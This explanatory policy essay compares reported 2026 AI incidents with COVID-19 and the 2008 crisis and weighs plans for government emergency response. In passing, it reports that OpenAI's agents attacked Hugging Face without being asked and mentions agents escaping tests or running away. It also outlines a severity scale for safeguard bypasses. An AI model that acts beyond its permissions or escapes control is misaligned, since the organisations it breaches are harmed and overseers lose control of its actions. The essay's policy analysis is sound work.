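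Stricter safeguards can make this problem worse. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If officials demand tighter filters after every reported bypass, the people defending computer systems may find AI less useful.

Hugging Face handled public communication better than many health officials had during the pandemic. Its first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and said the company was still checking whether customers were affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks this notice showed the right level of certainty. The first American advice on masks lacked that caution. Hugging Face's fuller account of 27 July added that the attack had reached customer content, and three days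 later the company corrected its description of other organisations' role.

The government communicated much less about Fable. Duncan reported that it had given no official explanation nearly a week after the order. Most of what the public knew came from Anthropic, unnamed officials and a social media post by Sacks. Other AI companies could not tell from this how to avoid the same treatment.

### Plans for the next emergency

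In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil proposed borrowing from the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, still in force when Wasil wrote, directed agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but did not specify what the government should do if a test found one.

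Wasil wanted the government to copy several features of the pandemic office. Officials would look for threats that no existing agency covers, such as AI systems that escape human control, and decide in advance which agency does what. They would also plan with other countries, hold drills, and keep a direct line to the president. In one of his examples, a whistleblower reveals that a widely available model can help design a new biological weapon, and officials have only a short time to act before the method spreads.

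Some of this would have been useful in June 2026, when a warning reached the Treasury only because Jassy happened to be on the phone to the White House. Wasil acknowledged limits to the comparison. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, and dangerous biological research happens in regulated facilities. Biological threats also resemble one another more than AI threats do, so a plan for stolen models may not help with an agent that escapes from a test. The pandemic office itself was largely empty by 2025, so copying its design would not protect an AI office from neglect.

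In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues compared COVID-19 with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the WannaCry attack, and named four factors that help explain why some crises lead to lasting international rules.

- Framing is whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as part of a larger threat.
- Authority is whether somebody can decide quickly, and whether others accept that person's right to do so.
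- Pathways are the laws, forums and procedures that already exist for carrying out decisions.
- Incentives are whether the main actors have enough to gain from reform to keep it going.

Countries coordinated less well against COVID-19 than they had in the 2008 financial crisis. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make countries cooperate, and national policies ranged from voluntary advice in Sweden to strict "zero-COVID" rules in China. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. In 2008, the central banks and finance ministries already existed and understood how a banking panic spreads, and every major economy was in trouble at once.

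The 2026 incidents look more like COVID-19 than like 2008 on these criteria. It was easy to blame OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face and treat it as one company's mistake. Lutnick had authority over Fable, but people disputed it, and he could use it only through an export law that Commerce had never used this way. The United States and China each want to lead in AI, so their incentives still conflict.

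Three cases are too few to test the factors they suggest, especially when the researchers already know how each one ended. Chatham House also notes that the success of the 2008 response remains disputed, and its verdict on COVID-19 is mainly about international cooperation. A country can do some things well even when the world as a whole coordinates badly, as Britain did with its fast vaccination programme.

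Wilkinson and colleagues recommend putting the missing parts in place before a crisis: a formal role for AI safety institutes, agreed conditions that trigger it, and tested methods for shutting models down. No such conditions existed in June, when Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether a narrow bypass was an emergency.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this could give officials a trigger that companies would accept. But it is voluntary, the companies are writing it themselves, and it covers only people getting around a model's safeguards. It would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, because nobody had asked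 them to attack Hugging Face.

The paper also recommends diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could stop either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. This works only if the government responsible knows about the agent, and the Australian case shows that a government can be the last to find out.

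In October, President Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of improving American incident reporting. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will review how agencies learn about AI breaches, bypasses and other failures, and recommend better responses, including ones that use existing government powers. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), its four leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None comes from Commerce or the Treasury, the two departments at the centre of the June response. The Force was still working on its report in early December, so the federal government had no published plan for the next incident.

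### Five things that helped in 2020

The hopeful commenter on Christiano's 2022 post credited five factors for good early responses to COVID-19. These are one person's impression, but they are useful for checking how ready governments are for an AI emergency.

One factor was whether panicking politicians had advice from someone who understood the problem. In June they only partly did. Jassy got through to them, and his company's finding was real, if minor. The government also employed people who could judge the finding, at CAISI in Lutnick's department. They later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. It is unclear whether anyone asked for their view before the order went out.

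One participant considered experience with SARS irrelevant to AI. But the incidents of 2026 may turn out to be AI's equivalent of SARS, because they were survivable and exposed specific weaknesses. After a small MERS outbreak, South Korea wrote an emergency testing law that it needed five years later. Congress has not yet passed a similar law for AI.

The participant also mentioned how much people trusted institutions compared with their neighbours' opinions. When the government needs only one company to comply, public trust matters less and trust between officials and that company matters more. That trust was poor in June because the administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute over a Pentagon contract. If an AI emergency required millions of people to stop using a common tool, public trust would matter as much as it did in 2020.

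The United States looks strongest in technological capacity, although most of that capacity belongs to companies. In an emergency, the government would depend on the firms whose systems might have caused it.

The last factor was a government's ability to do many things quickly. The order on Fable does not test this, because it took one letter to one company. In a larger incident, officials might have to identify the agents responsible, warn the organisations those agents had entered, get several developers to stop their models and keep allied governments informed, all in the same week. That would be closer to contact tracing, which Britain took months to build.
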